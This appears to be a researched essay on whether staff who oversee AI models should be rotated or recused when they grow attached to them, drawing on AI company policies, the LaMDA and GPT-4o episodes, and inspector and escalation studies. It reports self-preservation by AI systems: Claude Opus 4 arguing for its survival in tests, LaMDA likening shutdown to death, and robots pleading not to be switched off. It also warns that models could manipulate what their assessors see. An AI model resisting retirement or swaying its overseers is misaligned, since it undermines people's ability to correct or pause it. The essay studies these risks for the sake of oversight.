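# Rotation and recusal of staff who become attached to the AI systems they oversee

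## What would it mean to rotate or recuse the people who oversee an AI system?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ people to keep those systems within limits. These people test a model before its public release, monitor its behaviour afterwards, and decide how much it may do without approval. An overseer is anyone with a say over such limits, whether they work for the developer or an outside body. The limits are called the system's controls: its permissions, the monitoring of its behaviour, the conditions on its release, and the power to pause or retire it.

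An overseer may grow fond of an AI system, build a career on it, or own shares in the company that sells it. Auditors, bank supervisors and judges can have similar ties, and their fields have relied on two remedies, rotation and recusal. Rotation moves an overseer to other work after a fixed term. Recusal removes a person from a particular decision because of a tie that could bias it. Whether either remedy suits an AI company depends a good deal on what its overseers decide.

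### Who oversees an AI system, and what they decide

In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described several groups that help with oversight. A preparedness team forecasts dangerous capabilities. Alignment researchers study whether models reliably follow human intent. Platform safety teams monitor how people use deployed models and how those models behave, and take enforcement action when needed. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, assesses the risks.

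These groups have different roles in deciding whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and can ask for deeper testing if the evidence is thin. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends release, asks for more evaluation, or proposes stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

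Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a shorter chain of review. The company's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Those two people also decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from the report.

In both companies, then, the people who sign seldom know the model best. The testers and researchers who write the reports may have no vote, but they choose which results to stress and which anomalies to mention. Attachment can affect either the reports or the sign-off, so a rule that covered only the signatories would miss much of its influence.

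OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with probes on a model's internal activity, then moves through a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation before a human responds. Monitoring staff therefore mostly see what the automated stages have flagged. There are also now a few embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, though that access varies a lot in practice.

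Five of the decisions that these people make, or shape, matter most here:

- Widening permissions. Someone lets the model use more tools, reach more data or the open internet, or act without a person's approval.
- Loosening monitoring. Someone raises the threshold at which an alarm reaches a human, samples fewer of the model's actions, or exempts a whole category of use.
- Closing an incident. Someone concludes that a piece of worrying behaviour now has an adequate explanation. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets its legal duties, an investigation has to establish the root cause, scope and impact, while a retrospective follows only "if needed".
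- Approving release, inside the company or to the public.
- Retiring a model, which means withdrawing it from service.

A person who favoured the system would lean towards giving it more access, monitoring it less, ending inquiries into it quickly, releasing it early and retiring it late.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of this monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Someone will eventually propose reducing that overhead, and an overseer will have to respond to the proposal.

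### What counts as an attachment

An attachment is an emotional, professional or financial tie that gives an overseer a reason other than the evidence to favour a system. Many overseers with such a tie still judge the system well.

Attachment can be emotional. For example, a tester who talks with a model every working day might come to enjoy the conversations and find it hard to recommend that the company switch the model off.

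Professional investment is the attachment that comes from having built, approved or publicly defended a system. For example, if an engineer assured the board that a model was safe to release and a troubling transcript turns up months later, the engineer has to decide whether the transcript is a fluke or a sign that the assurance was wrong. It is much more comfortable to decide that it is a fluke.

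SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described an advertisement for a head of preparedness, who leads the technical work under the *Preparedness Framework*. The job offered more than $500,000 a year plus equity. Equity is worth more when the company does well, and holding back a profitable model could make it worth less. Whoever took the job would have this financial interest from the first day, before forming a view of any model.

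These ties attach to different things, which affects the choice of remedy. Shares tie a person to the company, so moving that person from one model to another doesn't change the tie. Fondness may be for one model in particular, and distance may weaken it. Professional investment is in a person's own record, so an engineer who moves to another team still wants the assurance they gave last spring to look right, but they no longer decide how to interpret the autumn transcript. The evidence on how often overseers of AI systems form emotional ties at all is recent.

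### Rotation, recusal and capture

Under rotation, every overseer moves on at the end of a fixed term, whatever their conduct, so nobody has to accuse anyone. This limits tenure, the time one overseer spends on the same company or system. However, it also moves overseers who have not become attached.

Recusal is narrower than rotation, since the overseer keeps the job and gives up only one decision or one class of decisions. But it requires someone to notice that a particular overseer has a tie and judge it strong enough to matter. This is simple when the tie is a shareholding, which appears in a record and has a value. No such record exists for liking a colleague, let alone a model, and an overseer who sincerely feels impartial will not volunteer to step aside.

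Rotation or recusal may come with a cooling-off period, a required wait before a person can return to a post or join the organization they oversaw. Without one, a company could rotate a reviewer out and bring them back two weeks later. An outside evaluator could also spend the last months of an assessment hoping for a job offer from the company they are assessing.

Rotation and recusal are supposed to prevent capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the party they oversee. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard rationale for rotating regulators, which is to stop "cognitive capture", where overseers take on the assumptions or blind spots of the firms they regulate. Attachment can lead to capture, but so can hearing one side's account for years, even without affection or a bribe.

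Writers on AI use "rotation" in different senses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* applies the idea mostly to software. Developers would swap model versions, or replace the AI agents that watch other agents, so that no monitor grows too used to one pattern of collusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI help, to prevent fatigue and the "cognitive surrender" that comes from long exposure to AI agents. This is closer to factory shift rotation than to an auditor's multi-year terms. The same paper also proposes separating roles so that nobody who benefits from an AI output approves it, which amounts to a standing recusal for everyone who benefits.

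*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also makes a recommendation that is in tension with moving people around: organisations should have their staff keep practising the underlying work unaided, or they may end up with nobody who understands it well enough to oversee it. The central difficulty with both rotation and recusal is that the people who know a system best are often those most closely tied to it, because the knowledge and the tie develop through the same months of work. If an organisation removes someone because of that tie, it also loses their knowledge. Someone who built a monitor knows what it misses, and someone who has read thousands of a model's transcripts may notice a change in its behaviour that a newcomer would take for normal.

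In ordinary capture, a bank reaches its examiner only through its employees, but an AI system itself talks with its overseers, works beside them, and can argue to each of them for looser limits. It may also supply the evidence they use to assess it. Anthropic warns that AI systems could come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate what the assessors see.

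### The eighteen-month reviewer

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at an AI company has supervised one model for eighteen months. The model writes and runs code on the company's own machines. She likes working with it because it is quick and good-humoured and explains itself well. She also helped design the monitoring that holds back its riskier actions until a person has looked at them. The engineering teams now complain that nearly all of the alarms are false and that they spend hours a day waiting. She has to decide whether to loosen the monitoring as they want, so that most flagged actions go through at once and a person checks only a sample afterwards.

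She is well placed to make the decision. She has cleared hundreds of alarms, so she knows which ones are false. When she asks the model about a flagged action, it clearly explains why the action was harmless, and as far as she can tell, its explanations have always been true. She may be right to say yes.

But her ties also bear on the decision, and they could push her in different directions. Her liking for the model favours trusting it. Having helped design the monitoring, she could be protective of it, or she could believe it is good enough to still work if reduced. She also has a stake in the model's reputation after clearing its actions for eighteen months, since a serious problem now would lead people to ask what she had missed.

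A twelve-month rotation would have moved her to another post six months ago. The request would then have gone to someone with no fondness for the model and no record to defend, but also much less feel for the alarms. Recusal would leave her in the post and give this one decision to a colleague. That would be hard to justify, because she has broken no rule and "she likes it" is a thin basis for taking a decision away from a competent professional. The colleague would probably also begin by asking what she thought, so her view could still influence the decision.

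### Do AI developers have such rules for their own staff?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule that rotates staff off a system they oversee after a fixed time, or one that recuses them from decisions because they are attached to it. This finding does not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and any developer may have unpublished internal conflict-of-interest rules.

The nearest thing to rotation is in an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The company's leaders may reappoint members for "continuity of knowledge and experience", and the framework doesn't limit reappointments, so a member could serve for a decade. OpenAI says it wants new people for their fresh perspective and doesn't mention ties to a model. The terms don't apply to the monitoring staff,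 the researchers who write the reports, or the executives who make the final decision. They would apply to the eighteen-month reviewer only if she sat on the group.

Even this much may not last. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* classed its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But Constantin had already reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds no rule on rotation or recusal and refers readers to the same appendix for the details of deployment governance.

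Anthropic's policy has a conflict-of-interest test for external reviewers. When the company engages one for a Risk Report, the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review, and anyone above them in their reporting line must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers also may not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic, or share a home with them. The sections on governance and review contain no similar test for the company's own overseers. They set no term for the Responsible Scaling Officer and no procedure for stepping aside. They do require additional people to be involved in two situations. If an employee complains about the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive the complaint. If the case for going ahead rests mainly on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk, the board and the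 company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

OpenAI likewise asks more of visitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for embedded evaluators that cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab taking part, explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

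Anthropic has a practical reason to treat its staff differently from outside reviewers. Anyone who holds shares in the company would fail its test for outside reviewers, and because it pays staff partly in equity, applying such a test to them would leave almost no one to carry out internal reviews. Even for outsiders, the test covers only ties to the company and its people, so a reviewer who had grown very fond of Claude, Anthropic's model, after a year of talking to it would pass.

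## Do people who work with AI systems become attached to them?

Some do. In 2022 a Google engineer came to believe that the chatbot he was testing was a person. There is far more evidence of attachment among the public. For example, thousands of people protested when OpenAI withdrew a model they liked. But those users had no say over the model's controls, so their feelings may not reflect how overseers feel.

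### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots. As Tiku reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), he had signed up to check whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. When he asked it about religion, he noticed it writing about its own rights and personhood and decided to press further. The NZ Herald reported that he spent 500 hours talking with it over six months.

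One exchange concerned Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, the fictional rule that a robot must protect itself unless doing so would mean harming a human or disobeying an order. Lemoine objected that the law seemed to make robots slaves. LaMDA replied with a question about how a butler differs from a slave. When Lemoine answered that a butler earns wages, LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this as a sign that LaMDA was aware of its own needs, and told Tiku that it had led him "down the rabbit hole".

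In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", with transcripts in which the system produced text comparing being turned off to death. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching its confidentiality policy, then fired him the following month, as reported in Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*.

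Just before he lost access to his account, Lemoine wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues. He called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked them to look after it while he was away, but nobody replied. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) quotes a later blog post in which he told the system that he missed it.

Lemoine's belief also affected the evidence he collected. In the transcript he published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, he told the system he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed enthusiastically. When Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine's explanation was that Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had given her the answer she wanted, but this would also account for the answers he got.

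Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody except Lemoine had claimed it seemed alive. The company was defending itself at the time, and its count covers only people who made that claim, so an engineer who had merely become fond of LaMDA would not be included. Agüera y Arcas wrote in *The Economist* that he had "felt the ground shift" under his feet and increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. He still rejected Lemoine's conclusion, which shows that a reviewer can have a strong impression of a mind without concluding that there is one.

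Lemoine was an ordained mystic priest who said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and only afterwards tried to prove it by experiment. Few testers would do the same. But he wasn't a careless employee. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that she had introduced Lemoine to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". He had worked at the company for seven years and had helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from machine learning systems, so technical knowledge didn't keep him from reaching his conclusion.

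### Affection for models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Later evidence about laboratory staff is thin. The clearest example concerns Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired in January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic described the model as beloved by many users inside and outside the company. It gave this as one reason for keeping Opus 3 available after retirement to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. The other reason was that the model is unusually interesting to study.

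Retirement is one of the controls on an AI system, and in this case affection, including that of some employees, openly helped to soften it. The stakes were low, since keeping an old chat model running mostly costs money and gives it no new permissions. Anthropic didn't say how many of its staff felt this way, or whether the people who made the decision were among them.

The decision followed a policy the company had announced a few months earlier. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Before retiring a model, the company will also interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, though the company did not promise to act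 on them.

Anthropic gave four reasons for treating retirement as costly:

- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, and turned to more worrying behaviour when the testers left it no other option.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers still have things to learn from old models.
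- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic called this the most speculative of the four.

Concern for attached users also came up in the first trial of the interviews. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement, but its requests included more support for people who had come to value a specific model. Anthropic responded with a support page for them. With Opus 3, the company went further by acting on a preference about the model's own future. Opus 3 had expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays before posting them but do not edit them. Anthropic's documentation, *Model deprecations*, still lists users' attachment to specific models and risks to model welfare among the downsides of retirement.

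Concern for model welfare makes affection harder to recognise as a bias. An overseer at Anthropic who argues against retiring a model may be fond of it, or she may be weighing its welfare, which her employer officially takes seriously. She could make the same argument in either case.

Some public evidence from OpenAI points the other way. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and wrote in November 2025 that he hoped it "dies soon". GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. At the launch of its successor, GPT-5, OpenAI's presenters had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. One hostile post and a joke on stage are little evidence of what most employees felt, but they show that people who work at the company that built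 a popular model don't always become fond of it.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model as an option. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and it did so on 13 February despite larger protests.

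Two studies counted what the protesters wrote. One of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. Two coders read every post and found signs of a personal bond with the model, such as treating it as a companion, in about 27%. About 13% described dependence on it for work, and 6% contained both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

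Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts. Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
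| Its conversational style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

Researchers disagree about what the protest meant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets it as grief at a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Wu argues that it was more than a preference for one model, because many users were judging fairness or the quality of the replacement. Wu's counts support this interpretation, since most of the posts that gave a reason didn't mention trust or a relationship. The categories may also overlap. Of the posts that cited personal support and shared history, 63% also cited trust or a relationship, so a tie that began in work often had an emotional side.

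Neither study can show how common such feelings are, because people who didn't care about GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

Even so, this small group had an effect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. Roughly this happened in August 2025, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work across and had preferred the model's style and warmth. Those users had to campaign publicly to get the retirement reversed, whereas an overseer with the same feelings could recommend in a report that the model be kept.

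### How common is emotional use?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects its users emotionally. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as a user seeking support, expressing affection or calling the model a friend. They also received 4,076 survey responses from a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and from its heaviest users. Only a minority in each group considered ChatGPT a friend. Most of about 6,000 heavy users almost never triggered a given classifier, but a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

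The researchers followed these heavy users over three months. For most of them, emotional language stayed level or declined, and it rose only in a small group. That counts against the idea that everyone who spends long enough with an AI system grows fond of it, although three months is short compared with the eighteen that an overseer might spend with one model.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. Researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the trial. Participants were split into nine groups. A third used text, a third used a voice with an engaging personality and a third used a more distant, professional voice. Within each third, some had personal conversations, some had practical ones and some chose their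 own topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The assignments mattered less than the researchers had expected. People told to discuss personal matters, such as a treasured memory, did not become more dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. They were slightly less dependent once Phang and colleagues adjusted for time spent using it. The clearest pattern was that, in every group, people who chose to use the chatbot the longest reported more emotional dependence and less contact with others.

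That link is a correlation. Heavy use may make people dependent, or people inclined to depend on a chatbot may use it more. Which of these is true matters for overseers, because their hours with a model come from their job and not from a wish for company. Their long hours are a warning sign if heavy use causes dependence, but not if dependence mainly leads to heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how much dependence came from using one at all. It required 140 minutes of use in total, and Lemoine's 500 hours are more than two hundred times that.

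In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which Platformer calculated to be 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how common milder fondness is, though such fondness could bias an overseer toward giving a model the benefit of the doubt even if it did no harm to the overseer's own life.

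### Robots that ask to stay on

Experiments with robots come closer to an overseer's decision, because participants are told to switch a machine off. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) had participants play a guessing game alongside a cat-faced robot that was either clever or unhelpful, and either agreeable or not. The experimenter then told them to turn it off, and the robot pleaded with them not to. The study measured hesitation, not refusal, and people hesitated about three times as long over the clever, agreeable robot as over the unhelpful, disagreeable one.

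Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 participants work with a small humanoid robot that behaved either sociably or like a plain machine, then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, and the rest took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. The most common reason people gave for leaving it on was that the robot had asked them to.

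The participants had known the robot for only a few minutes, so long familiarity can't explain what they did. The robot's warmth can't explain all of it either, since the people who hesitated longest had a robot that behaved like a plain machine until it objected. Leaving the robot on also had no downside for them, and nobody had told them that it might be dangerous. An overseer, by contrast, has both a reason and a duty to pause a misbehaving model.

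Julie Carpenter, who studies how people relate to robots, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel for research she completed in 2013. Their robots were remote-controlled and could not talk, but some soldiers named them, and some described sadness as well as anger when an explosion destroyed one. They told her that these feelings did not affect their work. Carpenter was less sure, and worried that a soldier might hesitate to send a favourite robot into danger. She relied on what soldiers remembered and were willing to admit, and did not observe their decisions. Still, her interviews suggest that trained professionals can become attached to a machine that does nothing to encourage it, and can continue to send it into danger.

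### Why people see minds in machines

Psychologists explain much of this through anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for this habit, including an evolutionary one. Because failing to notice a predator is more dangerous than mistaking a windblown bush for one, human perception may have evolved to detect too many agents rather than too few. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched simple shapes move around a screen described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

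Language strengthens the effect. Until recently, almost anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person, so fluent conversation was good evidence of a mind. Users attributed understanding to ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed very simple rules, and researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues call the modern version "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. They argue that people may still respond to an AI system as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer program. They leave open whether AI systems have some of the mental abilities people attribute to them.

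*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a test of how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship, draws on an older theory by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. According to the theory, people are more likely to anthropomorphise something when their knowledge of human minds readily seems to fit it, when they want to understand and predict it, and when they need company. Overseers may be no lonelier than anyone else, but much of their job is predicting what a model will do next, and it is often easier to do this by asking what a chatbot "wants" than by thinking about its internal computations. The work itself may therefore encourage them to see the model as a person.

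People can see a mind in an AI system without becoming attached to it. An overseer who attributes intentions to a model might even distrust it more. Kaffee and colleagues account for attachment to chatbots using attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between children and their carers. A chatbot is always available, appears to respond to how a person feels, and carries no risk of rejection. These features matter most to people who seek comfort, and probably less to a tester who spends the day trying to make a model misbehave.

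### The missing evidence on overseers

None of these studies measured attachment among people who test, monitor or approve AI systems. The argument that such people become attached relies on Lemoine, on Anthropic's brief remark about its own staff, and on extrapolation from users, laboratory volunteers and soldiers.

The extrapolation could overestimate or underestimate how attached overseers become. Overseers see more of a model's failures than most users do, and some monitoring staff hardly talk to it, since they mostly read actions that automated systems have flagged. Both should make affection less likely. But a tester may spend far more time with a model than the trial's participants did, and may come to rely on it for daily work, as the bomb-disposal soldiers relied on their robots. On the present evidence, an attachment as strong as Lemoine's is probably rare among overseers. A milder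 liking seems quite likely in those who talk with a model every day, but nobody can yet estimate how common it is.

AI companies could start to find out at little cost whether their staff become attached to the models they work on. OpenAI has already asked thousands of ChatGPT users whether they consider it a friend and whether a change in its personality would distress them. A company could ask its testers the same questions when they begin work on a model and again every few months, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who work on the same model without talking to it. It would be best to do this before adopting any rule that removes attached overseers, because after that, staff could lose their posts for answering honestly.

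## Does long contact change how overseers judge?

In studies of restaurants and factories, inspectors who were new to a site reported roughly 4% to 18% more problems than inspectors who had been there before. In a study of medical device plants, an inspector's findings predicted later product recalls less accurately once that inspector had made a return visit.

None of these researchers measured whether the inspectors liked the people they inspected, so the studies test the effect of repeated contact, and attachment is only one possible cause of that effect. An inspector who feels no attachment can still overlook things in a familiar building or be reluctant to report a fault they missed last time.

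### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves. Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, gave the classic demonstration in 1976. Each participant played a financial executive at a struggling company that had $10 million to spend on one of two product lines. Some chose the line themselves, and others read that someone else had chosen it. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines.

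Staw's participants gave far more money to a failing product line when they had picked it themselves, even though who made the first choice has no bearing on which line will do better next.

Long contact could change how overseers judge in at least two ways. People might look only for good news about a choice they made, or they might look at everything and judge it unevenly. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt tested both possibilities in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (2012). In one experiment, 164 students either made an investment decision or inherited a similar one, then learned that it had gone badly. They picked four of eight expert reports to read, knowing which argued for spending more and which for stopping. They rated how credible, relevant and expert each report was, then decided how much of €20 million to invest.

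Students who had made the original decision and students who had inherited it both chose an almost even mix of reports. But those who had made the decision rated the reports with a bias towards spending more, compared with ratings from a separate group that had no decision to make. Those who had inherited it showed no such bias. The students who had made the decision invested €11.48 million on average, against €8.66 million for those who had inherited it, and the biased ratings accounted for about a third of the gap. The bias appeared again in a further experiment, in which the researchers handed out the reports instead of letting students choose them.

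Schultze and colleagues propose that unwelcome information attracts more attention, so people examine it harder and find more wrong with it. Someone who wants to be fair can make a point of reading both sides, but will find it much harder to notice that they are judging one side more strictly.

An engineer who had vouched for a model's safety could misjudge a troubling transcript. She might read one colleague's argument that it is serious and another's that it is a fluke, find more flaws in the first, and conclude in good faith that the model can stay as it is. Telling her to consider the other side would do little, because she has already considered both arguments.

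Research on hiring is closer to this case than research on investment. Schultze and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people who had selected a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more generously than people who had not made the selection. Other researchers have described bankers who stick with bad loans.

However, Staw's original result has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants gave more to whichever product line was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this failure and one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*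 (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

Staw asked the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, but Białek and colleagues left out this step. If writing a justification helps commit people to their choice, the omission could explain the different result. Staw's version would then be the better model of an overseer, who usually has to argue for a release in writing. But this is a guess, and the evidence as a whole suggests that escalation happens in some settings and not in others.

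The usual remedy is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the earlier one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. At an AI company, this would be a form of recusal in which the person who approved a model does not decide whether a later incident undermines the approval.

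### Cultural capture and relational distance

Escalation concerns a person's own past decisions, but an overseer can also drift towards the views of the people they oversee. The legal scholar James Kwak calls one form of this "cultural capture". He was trying to explain why American financial regulators were so permissive before the 2008 crisis, even though few had taken anything resembling a bribe.

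According to Kwak, regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people they know or deal with often (relationships). These influences matter most when a question is hard and the evidence doesn't settle it. For example, a regulator who can't work out whether a new financial product is dangerous has to rely partly on who seems trustworthy.

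An overseer at an AI company could be swayed in all three ways. The engineers who want fewer alarms may share her training, earn more than she does and eat lunch at the next table. Status might also bias her toward the model, since she may defer to a system that writes better code than she can.

Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion. A regulator may agree with a bank because she admires the people who work there, or because the bank is right, and she may not know which. Her opinions alone can't show which it is, so it helps to look at what regulators do.

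Relational distance is how far apart two parties are socially, including how well they know each other and how often they meet. The sociologist Donald Black argued that people use the law more readily against strangers than against those close to them. In the 1980s Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite looked for this pattern among Australian business regulators. They found that agencies closer to the companies they regulated tended to enforce the rules more gently.

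They compared agencies, so their findings don't show that an individual inspector becomes gentler over time. Gentle enforcement may also be sensible for an agency that deals with the same few companies every month, because it can ask for a repair and come back to check. An agency that seldom sees the same company twice must rely mostly on penalties.

There is also some evidence about individual relationships. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite research in which government inspectors who had continuing relationships with companies gave them the benefit of the doubt and imposed milder penalties. Short and her colleagues suspected that private auditors would behave similarly, because returning auditors might come to identify with a factory's managers and might keep checking the same things as last time.

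### Inspectors who come back

To test this, Short and colleagues obtained records from one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which checks working conditions at factories that supply multinational brands. The records covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors looked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. In about 15% of the audits, at least one member of the team had audited the same factory before. Those audits reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5.

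This effect is small. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, so the financial tie mattered about twice as much as familiarity with the factory. Teams whose members had more years of auditing experience reported more violations, although each extra year added less. This is somewhat encouraging for rotation, since an auditor who moves to another factory keeps that general experience but starts without the familiarity that went with reporting slightly fewer violations.

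The effect was larger in Florida's restaurants. Some hygiene inspectors are much stricter than others, so changing inspectors can raise or lower the number of reported violations regardless of familiarity. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, adjusted for these differences and found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a restaurant.

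If the problem is attention, reminding overseers what to check may be cheaper than moving them. Florida also gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) reports that inspectors then detected 11% more violations. The reminders could help any inspector, whether new to a restaurant or not, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of familiarity. But it does suggest that inspectors overlook a fair number of violations they would check for if prompted.

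Counting violations is an imperfect way to measure changes in inspectors' judgement, because a lower count may mean that the plant has improved. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) instead followed medical device plants for seven years and modelled how the risk of a later product recall related to what investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball said recalls are a more objective measure because they are "hard to manipulate".

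The findings from an FDA investigator's first visit to a medical device plant predicted recalls well, but findings from later visits by the same investigator were much less informative, as Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose with these repeat visits, whatever the investigator concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* put the increase at 21% for a second inspection and 57% after a third.

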